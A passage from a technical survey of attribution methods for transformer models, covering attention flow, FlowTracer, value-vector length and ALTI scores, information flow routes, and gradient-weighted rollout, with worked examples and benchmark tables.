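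Their proof assumes that blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues showed that this assumption can fail. Suppose a position gives 0.5 of its attention to each of two tokens, while the next layer gives that position only 0.5. Either token alone can deliver 0.5, but the two together can deliver no more than that. The tokens have the same effect on the payoff, so their Shapley values should be 0.25 each. A maximum-flow algorithm may instead assign 0.5 to one and nothing to the other, because this split has the same total as an even one.

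Metzger and colleagues repair the result by computing a separate maximum flow for each token and defining the payoff of a group as the sum of its members' flows. Each token then adds the same amount to the payoff regardless of the order in which tokens join the group, so its flow is its Shapley value. As they acknowledge, this is trivial, and the same construction would turn any list of scores into Shapley values.

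The dog and grass example shows how much the Shapley values depend on the payoff. Under the repaired definition, they are the flow scores of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.60, which add up to 1.45, but the pipes leading out of T have a total capacity of only 1. If the payoff is the amount that can flow to a group of inputs at the same time, the Shapley values are 0.25 for the dog, 0.20 for the grass and 0.55 for T.

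The payoff doesn't depend on the model's answer in either version. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct. Even the link to confidence is loose, since the calculation uses no output probabilities. Shapley values guarantee a fair division of whatever the payoff measures. Here that is attention capacity, so they don't show how far the probability of "dog" would fall without the dog patch. Measuring that would require a payoff based on the model's output.

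### Directing the flow toward an answer

*How Does Reasoning Flow?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowTracer, a method that builds the answer's position into the calculation. It is designed for training language models to reason. Such training usually rewards a correct final answer and gives all the tokens in the response equal credit. FlowTracer tries to identify the tokens that carried information from the question to the answer, so that they can receive more credit.

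It represents the question and the response as a single graph, with a connection from each token i to every later token k. The strength Wᵢₖ of the connection is the attention that k gives to i, averaged over heads and over the middle third of the layers. The weights of a token's incoming connections have a fixed total, but those of its outgoing connections do not, so influence could grow or shrink simply because many or few later tokens attend to a position. Many connections also lead to text that never affects the answer.

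FlowTracer handles both problems by working backward from the answer. It gives every answer token a value h of 1, then computes for each earlier token

h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k)

which measures how much of the token's influence can reach the answer by any route. It then rescales each connection:

W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i)

The rescaled connections leaving any token add up to h(i)/h(i) = 1, so the amount of flow stays the same as it passes through the token. Tokens with no path to the answer have h = 0 and are excluded.

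Suppose a question token feeds tokens u and v with strengths 0.5 and 0.3, and these feed the answer with strengths 0.2 and 0.6. Then h is 0.2 for u, 0.6 for v and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.28 for the question token. The rescaled connections are 0.10/0.28 = 0.36 to u and 0.18/0.28 = 0.64 to v. Most of the flow goes through v, although u attended more strongly to the question. Finally, FlowTracer divides one unit of flow equally among the question tokens, sends it forward and scores each token by how much passes through it. It treats connections as shares, as rollout does, and does not solve a maximum-flow problem.

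Dong and colleagues tested the scores on Qwen3-4B-Base with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model regenerate the rest of the response.

| Tokens blocked | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |

The scores evidently track something the model uses. But tokens with high flow also tend to receive a lot of attention, so blocking them removes more attention than blocking random tokens does. A comparison with the 20% of tokens that receive the most attention would have shown how much the path calculation adds.

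Dong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with one and a half times the usual credit for the 40% of tokens with the highest flow. With responses of up to about 1,000 tokens, the model then averaged 43.4% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% when the extra credit went to tokens chosen by raw attention and 39.4% with equal credit. Tracing the flow therefore accounted for about half of the gain over equal credit.

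The flow values were useful only as a ranking. On Qwen3-4B, using them directly as weights lowered the average from 37.1% to 28.7%, because a few tokens carried most of the flow. Many of the high-flow tokens were punctuation marks and line breaks, and giving extra credit only to such structural tokens produced most of the improvement. These tokens may collect information from the text before them, as Dong and colleagues believe, but their scores don't show which fact or step in that text mattered.

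FlowTracer directs the flow to where the answer is written and does not use the answer's probability, so a token that pushed the model toward a different answer can still score highly if the answer tokens attend to it. Dong and colleagues state that attention does not fully explain a model's reasoning and that they use it only to extract routes. Their method needs the answer to be in a known stretch of text, which rules out open-ended writing for now. They also expect noisier graphs for responses of 16,000 tokens or more. Because the reward depends only on the final result, the method can't always distinguish a useful intermediate step from reasoning that supported a wrong answer.

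## Counting the vectors that attention passes on

Rollout and flow ignore value vectors, so they can make a token seem to contribute a lot to a head's output when it contributes almost nothing. Other methods measure the vectors that the heads pass on.

### One vector per head and source

The attention update to a position is a sum with one term for each head h and source token j:

u = Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ fₕ(xⱼ)

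Here αₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to source j. The output-projected value vector, fₕ(xⱼ), is the source's value vector multiplied by that head's block of the matrix that combines the heads. Unlike attention weights, the terms can be compared across heads, because they all have the same number of components. Their sum equals the update exactly. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on this sum to trace the answers of vision-language models.

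### The length of each vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring each term by its length, ‖αf(x)‖, which is the attention weight times the length of f(x). In the example with the dog and the grass, suppose that head a's vector for the grass patch has length 0.1 and all the others have length 1. The lengths in layer 2 are then:

| Source position | Head a | Head b | Both heads |
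|---|---|---|---|
| P1 (dog) | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.15 × 1 = 0.15 | 0.20 |
| P2 (grass) | 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.59 |
| T (answer) | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.35 × 1 = 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.19 |

Head a's weight of 0.90 on the grass patch becomes a contribution of 0.09, less than a fifth of head b's 0.50. The bottom row compares the heads, and head b supplies 84% of the total. The last column compares the sources, and the grass patch's share falls from 70% of the mean attention weight to 50% of the total length. (As before, these figures describe positions, not the original patches.)

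Adding lengths assumes that the vectors point the same way. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this assumption by first adding a source's vectors from all heads and then measuring the length of the sum. For the grass patch, that length could be from 0.41 to 0.59, depending on the angle between the two heads' vectors.

They measured BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator token at the end of each paragraph receives very high attention weights, although earlier research had found that changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. For separators, the rank correlation between the attention weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out, which may explain why changing the weights has so little effect. For ordinary words, the correlation was −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length,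 while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06).

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether vector lengths can be used to find the right source word in German-to-English translation. For each English word, they picked the German word with the highest weight or the longest vector and compared the pairs with a reference alignment. When they used the English word the model had just read, the error rate in the best layer was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with lengths. When they used the English word the model was about to write, the error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%.

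Vector length was a less reliable guide to which layer to use. The layer with the longest vectors was the best in the first setting but had an error rate of 83.0% in the second.

Correcting for length may matter mainly for attention sinks. According to *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026), the value vectors of all other tokens have nearly the same length within a head, so the correction would barely change the order of those tokens. It would still change comparisons between heads.

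*VisiPruner* (2025) reports the same pattern in image tokens: image sinks have much shorter value vectors than other image tokens. In one example, image sinks received 0.053 of the attention weight, and when the researchers removed them, the weight on text sinks rose by 0.051. This may be why performance barely changed when Kang and colleagues blocked attention to image sinks in LLaVA-1.5. Most of the weight could have moved to other tokens with short value vectors.

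### Measuring what a position keeps

The update u leaves out the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues added it to the analysis, along with layer normalisation, in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. The standard deviation depends on all the terms together, but it is a known number in any given run, so dividing each term by it keeps the decomposition exact, apart from the learned shift, which belongs to no token.

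They then calculated how much of each position's new vector comes from other positions. This context-mixing ratio is the length of the part from other positions, divided by that length plus the length of the part from the position itself. The table gives averages for BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model.

| Calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights alone | 97.1% | 95.8% |
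| Vector lengths, attention alone | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and residual connection in equal shares, as in rollout | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths with residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Vector lengths with residual connection and layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's equal shares therefore overstate the mixing in these models by a factor of about 2.6 to 3. No fixed share would suit every position, because the ratio in BERT-base ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%.

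### Closeness to the resulting vector

A long vector can contribute little if others cancel it. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, therefore measured how close each vector comes to the sum. Their method is called ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. Let y be a position's vector after attention, the residual connection and layer normalisation, and let tⱼ be the part of it from source j, with all heads added together. The source's score is

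cⱼ = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁) / Σₖ max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tₖ‖₁)

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's components. Ferrando and colleagues chose this measure because a few components in these models have very large values, which would dominate if one squared them.

Suppose a position receives (3, 1) from a dog patch, (2, 0) from a grass patch and (−1, −1) from an attention sink. The sum is (4, 0), which has length 4. The sink's vector makes up 22% of the three vectors' total length, although it points away from the sum. The dog and grass vectors are each at distance 2 from the sum, so each has a closeness of 4 − 2 = 2. The sink's vector is at distance 6, which is more than 4, so its closeness is 0. ALTI therefore gives the dog and the grass 50% each and the sink nothing.

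The cut-off at zero can also hide a strong contribution. If one source sent (8, 0) and others reduced the sum to (4, 0), that source would score zero even though it contributed the most in the direction of the sum.

ALTI connects the last layer to the inputs by multiplying the layers' score matrices, just as rollout multiplies attention weights. In the two-layer example, suppose each layer has two heads, every residual vector has length 8, and all vectors point the same way. Closeness and length then give the same shares. If head a's vector for the grass patch has length 1 like the others, the final scores are 0.13 for the grass and 0.06 for the dog. If its length is 0.1, the scores are 0.07 and 0.05. Rollout gave 0.22 and 0.24 in both cases because it ignores the vectors' lengths.

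Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by removing up to half of a text's tokens, starting with the highest-scoring, and averaging the fall in the probability of the predicted class. They also tested keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, where a smaller fall is better. The table shows results for BERT on short movie reviews and on predicting whether a verb is singular or plural. GlobEnc combines vector lengths across layers by rollout, and integrated gradients averages gradients between a blank input and the real one.

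| Method | Reviews, top tokens removed | Reviews, only top tokens kept | Verbs, top tokens removed | Verbs, only top tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.074 | 0.270 | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.178 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 | 0.084 | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.372 | 0.088 |

Most of the gain over lengths came from measuring closeness. Ferrando and colleagues combined the layers in the same way for both measures and used Euclidean distance. Removing the top tokens from the reviews then lowered the probability by 0.300 when closeness was used to rank them and by 0.134 when length was used.

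### Information flow routes

ALTI adds the heads together before it measures closeness. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) applies the same formula to each head separately, so it can show which heads matter and how they connect the output to the inputs.

Their method treats the model as a graph. Each position has one node after attention and another after the feed-forward network in every layer, and the edges are the vectors that the model adds to form each node. The algorithm starts at the final vector of the position that predicts the next word, then works backward:

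1. It scores every incoming vector by its closeness to the node's vector. For attention, this means one score for each head and source token, plus one for the residual connection.
2. It adds the scores of all heads that connect the same two nodes.
3. It keeps the edges whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, and repeats the procedure from the nodes at their other ends.

The remaining edges are the routes. The heads stay separate until the second step, so one run of the model gives a score for every head and a map of the whole network.

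Ferrando and Voita tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end in "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified the heads involved by replacing activations with those from another sentence. The routes Ferrando and Voita found consisted largely of the same heads, plus a few that were active for nearly every sentence. Comparing the routes with those for sentences containing three different names removed these general-purpose heads. For 50 examples, their method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search that replaces activations.

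In Llama 2-7B, heads that mostly pass on the previous token were among the most important in their layers. Some heads that mattered most for addition were among the least important on ordinary web text.

A later benchmark, *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gave less favourable results. It kept only the connections a method scored highest and gave the rest the content they would carry for a contrasting input. It then measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer survived, with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections kept. The score is the average distance from full recovery, so 0 is best. The gradient-based method in the table estimates how the answer would change if each connection carried content from the contrasting input.

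| Model and task | Information flow routes | Random connections | Gradient-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, completing the name | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, completing the name | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, harder science questions | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Information flow routes did worse than random connections in three of the 11 combinations of model and task. This may be partly because the test favours connections that distinguish the two inputs, while the routes also include general-purpose ones. Even so, the method's recovery of known heads in GPT-2 Small was evidently a poor predictor of its performance on a larger model.

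### Direction and the role of attention sinks

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, retested the value of length and direction on four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their own measure is the share of the update's length that each vector supplies in the update's direction:

cₕⱼ = αₕⱼ × ‖fₕ(xⱼ)‖/‖u‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between fₕ(xⱼ) and u. The shares add up to 1 over all heads and sources, and a vector that opposes the update has a negative share. In the example with three vectors, the dog gets 0.75, the grass 0.50 and the sink −0.25.

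They ranked tokens by each measure, set the vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero in every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Attention weights gave the least accurate rankings in every model. Multiplying the weights by length improved the rankings, and including direction improved them further. The main comparison left attention sinks in place, because removing them disproportionately harms rankings based on weights or lengths.

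A separate experiment suggests that sinks do more than absorb spare attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's vectors were short but pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Shrinking them toward zero in layers 2 to 30 steadily worsened the model's predictions. Cunningham and Muça Cirone hypothesise that these vectors cancel the combined effect of many small weights on irrelevant tokens. Such cancellation can't be detected by measuring length alone, or by using ALTI, which sets negative closeness to zero.

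### What the vectors leave out

The feed-forward networks are the largest omission. ALTI and the measures of length stop before them. Information flow routes include each feed-forward network's output, but only as a single edge. This edge can show that the network changed the vector at T, but not whether it was responding to dog content or grass content. Since the network is nonlinear, its response to both together may not equal the sum of its responses to each. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a score called Value Zeroing that covers the whole layer, including the feed-forward network.

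These methods also take the attention weights as given. Suppose the word "animal" in a question has changed the vector at T so that its query matches the dog patch. The methods credit the dog patch for the vector it sends, but they don't credit "animal" for directing the head there. Without "animal", the head might attend to the grass instead, and one couldn't predict that from the original scores.

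An input can contribute a lot to a vector but little to the answer, because later layers may not use that contribution or the answer's score may not depend on its direction. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI cannot explain different output classes separately. A later version, ALTI-Logit, divides up the score of a chosen word. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that ALTI-Logit did better than layer-wise relevance propagation on GPT-2 but worse than a variant of that method on Llama 3.

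## Relevance scores from attention and gradients

Gradients show whether the vectors that attention heads output affect the chosen answer. The gradient for an attention weight is the rate at which the answer's score changes as that weight increases. One backward pass through the network computes this gradient for every attention weight in every head and layer.

### What a gradient adds

Let y be the logit of the chosen answer. As before, a head adds αₕⱼfₕ(xⱼ) to a position's update, where αₕⱼ is its attention weight on source j and fₕ(xⱼ) is the output-projected value vector. The gradient for that weight is

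∂y/∂αₕⱼ = g · fₕ(xⱼ)

where g holds the sensitivity of y to each component of the update. If the result is positive, more attention to source j would raise the answer's score. If it is negative, more attention would lower it. Multiplying the gradient by the weight estimates how much the delivered vector adds to the score. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes this product as favouring links that are both used and useful for the prediction.

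In the earlier example of a position that receives (3, 1) from a dog patch, (2, 0) from a grass patch and (−1, −1) from an attention sink, ALTI gave the dog and the grass 50% each. Suppose g is (0.1, −0.3). The dog's vector, the longest of the three, then adds 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 to this answer's score, while the grass and the sink add 0.2 each. For "cat", g and the three results would be different.

The gradient also reflects the update's later effects, including how the update changes later queries and keys. The link that brings the word "animal" from the question to T can therefore get credit for directing a later head to the dog patch.

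### The rule and a worked example

In 2021, Chefer, Gur and Wolf, in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, combined these products across layers. For each layer they compute

Ā = Eₕ((∇A ⊙ A)⁺)

where ∇A holds the gradients for the attention weights A, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, the plus sign replaces negative results with zero, and Eₕ averages over heads. The relevance matrix R starts as the identity matrix, because each token at first holds only its own content. From the first layer to the last, they update it by

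R ← R + Ā·R

This is the same as multiplying R by I + Ā, so the rule works like rollout with gradient-weighted attention. The row of R for the output position gives the relevance scores, which do not have to add up to 1.

The rule simplifies Transformer Attribution, a method the same three researchers presented in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. Transformer Attribution multiplies the gradients by scores from layer-wise relevance propagation instead of by the attention weights. Computing those scores requires special code for every type of layer, while the simpler rule needs only the attention weights and their gradients.

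The table applies the rule to the two-layer network with the dog and the grass. The gradients are invented and are the same for both heads in layer 1. Any gradient not listed is zero.

| Link | Attention weight | Gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, P2 takes from P1 (dog) | 0.90 | 2.0 | 1.80 |
| Layer 1, P2 takes from P2 (grass) | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Layer 1, T takes from P1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
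| Layer 2, head a, T takes from P1 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Layer 2, head a, T takes from P2 | 0.90 | −0.1 | −0.09, set to 0 |
| Layer 2, head b, T takes from P1 | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| Layer 2, head b, T takes from P2 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.60 |

After layer 1, the row of R for P2 is (1.8, 1.01, 0) and the row for T is (0.02, 0, 1). In layer 2, averaging the two heads gives T a link of (0.01 + 0.06)/2 = 0.035 to P1 and (0 + 0.60)/2 = 0.30 to P2. T's final scores are

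Dog: 0.02 + 0.035 × 1 + 0.30 × 1.8 = 0.595

Grass: 0.30 × 1.01 = 0.303

T itself: 1

Rollout gave the two patches almost equal scores, 0.24 and 0.22. The gradient rule gives the dog patch about twice the grass patch's score, and 0.54 of the dog patch's 0.595 comes through the grass patch's position. Head a's strong attention to the grass has no effect on the result, because its gradient is negative and the rule discards it. T's own score of 1 comes entirely from the identity matrix, and a heat map of the image omits it.

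### Models with separate image and text layers

LLaVA puts image and text tokens in one sequence, so the basic rule is enough. *DEX-AR* (2026) writes out this rule for each generated token. Other models, such as LXMERT, which answers questions about images, process the image and the text in separate streams. The streams exchange information through cross-attention layers, where the queries come from one stream and the keys and values from the other.

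Chefer and colleagues use four relevance matrices for such models. Rₜₜ links text tokens to text and Rᵢᵢ links image tokens to the image, and both start as identity matrices. Rₜᵢ links text tokens to the image and Rᵢₜ links image tokens to the text. These start at zero, because neither stream has yet received anything from the other. When text tokens attend to the image, the updates are

Rₜᵢ ← Rₜᵢ + (R̄ₜₜ)ᵀ · Ā · R̄ᵢᵢ

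Rₜₜ ← Rₜₜ + Ā · Rᵢₜ

The first update accounts for the mixing that has already happened within each stream. The second accounts for text content that the image tokens took up earlier and now pass back. When text tokens attend to each other, both Rₜₜ and Rₜᵢ change, because the text tokens also share any image content they hold. The rules for the image stream are the same, with text and image swapped.

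The bars on R̄ₜₜ and R̄ᵢᵢ mean that the matrices have been rescaled. Products of weights and gradients are usually tiny, so without rescaling, a token's context would count for almost nothing compared with the token itself. Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, scale each row to add up to 1, and add the identity back. For example, subtracting the identity from the row (1.003, 0.001) leaves (0.003, 0.001), which scales to (0.75, 0.25), and adding the identity back gives (1.75, 0.25).

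### The 2021 experiments

The first tests used ViT-Base, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. Two columns of the table give the area under the accuracy curve as pixels are removed. The third gives the percentage intersection over union with hand-drawn outlines on 4,276 photographs.

| Method | Most relevant removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
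|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.06 | 41.52 | 40.82 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.99 | 45.55 | 46.37 |
| Rollout | 20.05 | 53.10 | 55.42 |
| Transformer Attribution | 17.03 | 54.16 | 61.95 |
| Simpler gradient rule | 17.32 | 54.61 | – |

The two gradient methods did best, with similar scores. When Chefer and colleagues explained the photograph's true label instead of the model's prediction, the first column improved to 16.04 for Transformer Attribution and 16.72 for the simpler rule. Rollout can't improve this way because it produces the same map for every class.

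*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* also tests Transformer Attribution with parts removed. Using only the last layer gave an area of 18.01 in the first column. Raw attention from that layer scored 23.99, and composing the raw attention of all twelve layers brought this to 20.05. Using the output signal in one layer therefore helped more than composing raw attention across all the layers. A version that kept all the layers but dropped the gradient scored 18.23, but it still used relevance scores propagated from the chosen class, so it doesn't isolate the value of the output signal.

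Composition without an output signal did worse on questions about images. The next table gives results for LXMERT on 10,000 questions, using the same two removal tests on image tokens or text tokens. The differences for image tokens look small partly because the model can answer many questions from the text alone.

| Method | Image, most relevant first (lower is better) | Image, least relevant first (higher is better) | Text, most relevant first (lower is better) | Text, least relevant first (higher is better) |
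|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 54.17 | 61.34 | 32.56 | 38.32 |
| Rollout | 57.23 | 58.64 | 39.29 | 32.05 |
| Transformer Attribution | 52.75 | 61.46 | 21.68 | 48.24 |
| Gradient rule | 51.10 | 63.24 | 21.61 | 48.70 |
| Gradient rule, earlier R not added | 60.40 | 60.41 | 41.72 | 41.72 |

Rollout did worse than raw attention in every column. Adapting it to two streams can't be the only reason, because rollout also did worse on the first test with VisualBERT, which processes image and text in one sequence. It scored 58.41 there, compared with 50.85 for raw attention and 49.90 for the gradient rule.

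Following more of the network's connections therefore doesn't necessarily make an attribution better reflect what the answer depends on. Rollout adds up every route, including those that carry content the answer doesn't use. This may do little harm on ImageNet, because a photograph usually has one main object and most of what reaches the output position concerns it. But a question may be about a small detail, and rollout has no way to favour the routes that carry it.

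The last row of the table gives the results when Chefer and colleagues replaced R with Ā·R at each step instead of adding the two. They were the same in both directions, to within 0.01, so the scores apparently no longer ordered the tokens usefully. The row is therefore a rough baseline for an uninformative map. Rollout scored 32.05 in the last column, well below this baseline, which suggests that the words rollout ranked lowest were often ones the model needed.

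They also tested the methods on DETR, an object detector whose decoder attends to an encoded image, using the relevance map for each detected object as its outline. The gradient rule had an average precision of 13.1, compared with 7.2 for Transformer Attribution, 5.6 for raw attention and 0.1 for rollout. They counted an outline as correct if its intersection over union was at least 0.2, rather than the usual 0.5, and left out small objects, so even the best maps were crude outlines. Part of the lead over Transformer Attribution comes from the new cross-attention rules, since their version of that method used only the last cross-attention map.

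### How much the rule follows paths

The update for R looks like a way of tracing content from layer to layer. In September 2026, Cui and Fan, in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, argued that in practice it mostly adds up the layers. GAE is their name for the gradient rule. For three layers, the product expands to

(I + Ā₃)(I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁) = I + Ā₁ + Ā₂ + Ā₃ + (products of two or three layers)

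If the entries of each Ā are small, the entries of their products are much smaller. Cui and Fan ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through ViT-Base and found an average entry of 0.0000212. If every entry had that value, the product of two layers' matrices, with 197 tokens, would have entries of 197 × 0.0000212², or about 0.4% of a single layer's entries. Real entries vary widely, so this is only a rough estimate. However, a plain sum over the layers gave almost the same removal curves as the full rule.

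In the worked example, the dog's lead comes from one product, 0.30 × 1.8. If all the gradients were a hundred times smaller, that product would shrink by a factor of 10,000, while the single-layer terms would shrink by a factor of only 100. The dog would then score 0.0006 and the grass 0.0030. The grass scores higher once the gradients fall below about 46% of their values in the table. With gradients as small as those in ViT-Base, the rule would mostly credit each patch for what its position sent directly to T, and it would credit the grass for the dog content that arrived through the grass patch's position.

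Cui and Fan also object to the products in principle. If a model predicts an object's length in metres, an attention weight times its gradient is a contribution in metres, but the product of two such terms is in square metres, so adding the two makes no sense. For the same reason, the ranking of the scores depends on the scale of the output.

Chefer and colleagues' expansion describes the basic rule. They found similarly small entries in LXMERT and DETR, but the rescaling in the cross-attention rules keeps earlier mixing within each stream from becoming negligible in those models. The rescaling seems to matter more for DETR, where removing it lowered average precision from 13.1 to 11.7. On LXMERT's image tokens, removing it improved one test by 0.50 and worsened the other by 0.75. They point out that LXMERT uses only 36 image regions, and the top-ranked region is usually the same with or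 without rescaling.

### Evidence against an answer

Because the rule discards negative products, a patch showing whiskers can't score below zero for "dog", even if it makes "dog" less likely, so it may look the same as a patch with no effect. The rule can also give a positive score to a patch whose effects cancel. If one head's product for a patch is 0.3 and another's is −0.3, the total is zero, but the rule averages 0.3 and 0 to get 0.15. *DEX-AR* adds the heads before removing negative values, so opposing heads can cancel. In the worked example, this would lower T's link to P2 from 0.30 to 0.255 and give the dog 0.514 and the grass 0.258.

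Keeping all the negative values has mixed results. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* compares positive, complete and absolute gradients on ViT-Base. On photographs of two animals, complete gradients gave the chosen animal positive scores and the other negative ones, with less noise in the background. On photographs of a single animal, they failed to highlight the whole animal. The researchers' explanation is that all 1,000 classes then rely on the same region, leaving no second region for the negative scores to mark. Placing a second animal beside the first solved the problem. Absolute gradients highlighted both animals whichever class the researchers chose, so the sign seems to do much to distinguish the classes.

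The position of zero is itself partly arbitrary. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so it can attend more to one token only by attending less to others. In head a, moving 0.01 of the attention from the grass to the dog would raise the score by about 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.003. Adding 0.2 to all three of the head's gradients, making them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, would not change this result, but the grass's gradient would become positive and the rule would keep it. A constant vector included in all of a head's value vectors can cause such a shift. The head outputs that vector in full however its attention is distributed, so the vector contains no information about which token matters.

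One remedy is to explain the difference between two answers. In the same study, the model predicted "bald eagle" for a photograph labelled "kite" (the bird). The researchers mapped the difference between the two classes' logits, divided by the first, and found that the bird's white head counted as evidence for "kite". This led them to check the training data, where many photographs labelled "kite" showed bald eagles. The map alone didn't prove that these labels caused the mistake.

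### Confident models and feed-forward networks

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, which may be tiny when the model is confident. If y is a probability p, its gradient with respect to the answer's logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. This shrinks every gradient further back in the network too. Using the logit as y avoids this problem, but other parts of the network can also saturate, as in the earlier example where either a dog's head or its tail was enough.

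Saturation is common in image classifiers. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test that scaled down the pixel values of images given to Inception, a convolutional network. Above 60% of full strength, the activation vector in the deepest layer tested pointed in almost the same direction as for the original image, with a cosine distance below 0.01. Integrated gradients partly addresses this by averaging gradients over weaker versions of the input. However, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) that the stretches where the output barely changes still contribute disproportionately to the scores.

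Cui and Fan argue that one can't apply integrated gradients to attention weights alone, because the model computes the weights and the value vectors from the same features. They propose applying the method to the tokens that enter each attention block and adding up each patch's scores over all the blocks. They again measure attribution error rather than run removal tests, so their results don't show whether this approach predicts the effect of removing a patch better than the gradient rule does.

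The gradient rule only partly accounts for feed-forward networks. Each gradient passes through all the later feed-forward networks, so it reflects how they would respond to a small change in the attention weight. But the matrix R does not include these networks, and its identity matrix assumes that every token keeps its original content. In the worked example, 0.300 of the grass's score of 0.303 depends on that assumption. If the feed-forward network in layer 1 had erased the grass content at P2 but the gradients in layer 2 were the same, the grass would still score about 0.30. *LIG* (2026) proposes separate scores for attention and the feed-forward network within each layer, which could show such a change.

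Some evidence also favors dropping the attention weights and improving the gradients instead. *LibraGrad* (2024) reports that several transformer components disrupt the flow of gradients. In tests on eight architectures, correcting for this let a general gradient method match or outperform methods that combine gradients with attention.

### Using gradients to weight heads

Some later methods use gradients to adjust rollout. RFEM-Class, from *There is More to Attention* (2025), weights each layer's attention maps by class gradients. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) gives each head a single weight, the L1 or L2 norm of its gradients divided by the total for all heads. Rollout then uses the weighted average of the heads.

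In layer 2 of the worked example, the absolute gradients add up to 0.3 for head a and 1.6 for head b, so the L1 version of GMAR gives the heads weights of 0.16 and 0.84. This weighting lowers T's average attention to the grass patch from 0.70 to 0.56 and raises its average attention to the dog patch from 0.10 to 0.13. Head a's attention to the grass still adds to the grass patch's relevance score because GMAR ignores the sign of the gradient.

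Jo and colleagues tested GMAR on a large vision transformer with Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The L1 version had a deletion area of 10.62, compared with 12.17 for rollout and 10.09 for Grad-CAM. Its insertion area was 12.15, compared with 11.97 for rollout and 10.75 for Grad-CAM. The gain over rollout was clear on deletion but slight on insertion.

The gain did not carry over to a medical test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, studied a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They removed patches by blocking attention to them instead of painting over them. On 116 test scans, GMAR's deletion area was 0.445, against 0.413 for plain rollout and 0.512 for a random order. The intervals for GMAR and rollout overlap, so GMAR may not be worse, but there is no sign that it is better.

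A version of rollout that multiplies attention by gradients, similar to Chefer and colleagues' method, had an area of 0.336, level with Grad-CAM. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients, the area rose to 0.409, about the same as plain rollout. Most of the method's advantage on these scans therefore seems to come from targeting a specific class. The model was right only 57% of the time, and with black fill most methods scored about the same as a random order, so the result needs to be repeated on other models.

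### Decision-aware attention propagation

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, replaced GMAR's head weights with a weight for each patch. Their method, DAP, first computes a Grad-CAM score for every patch and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1. The token from which the model reads its answer gets a weight of 1. In every layer, DAP then multiplies the attention from position i to position j, with the identity matrix added, by both positions' weights:

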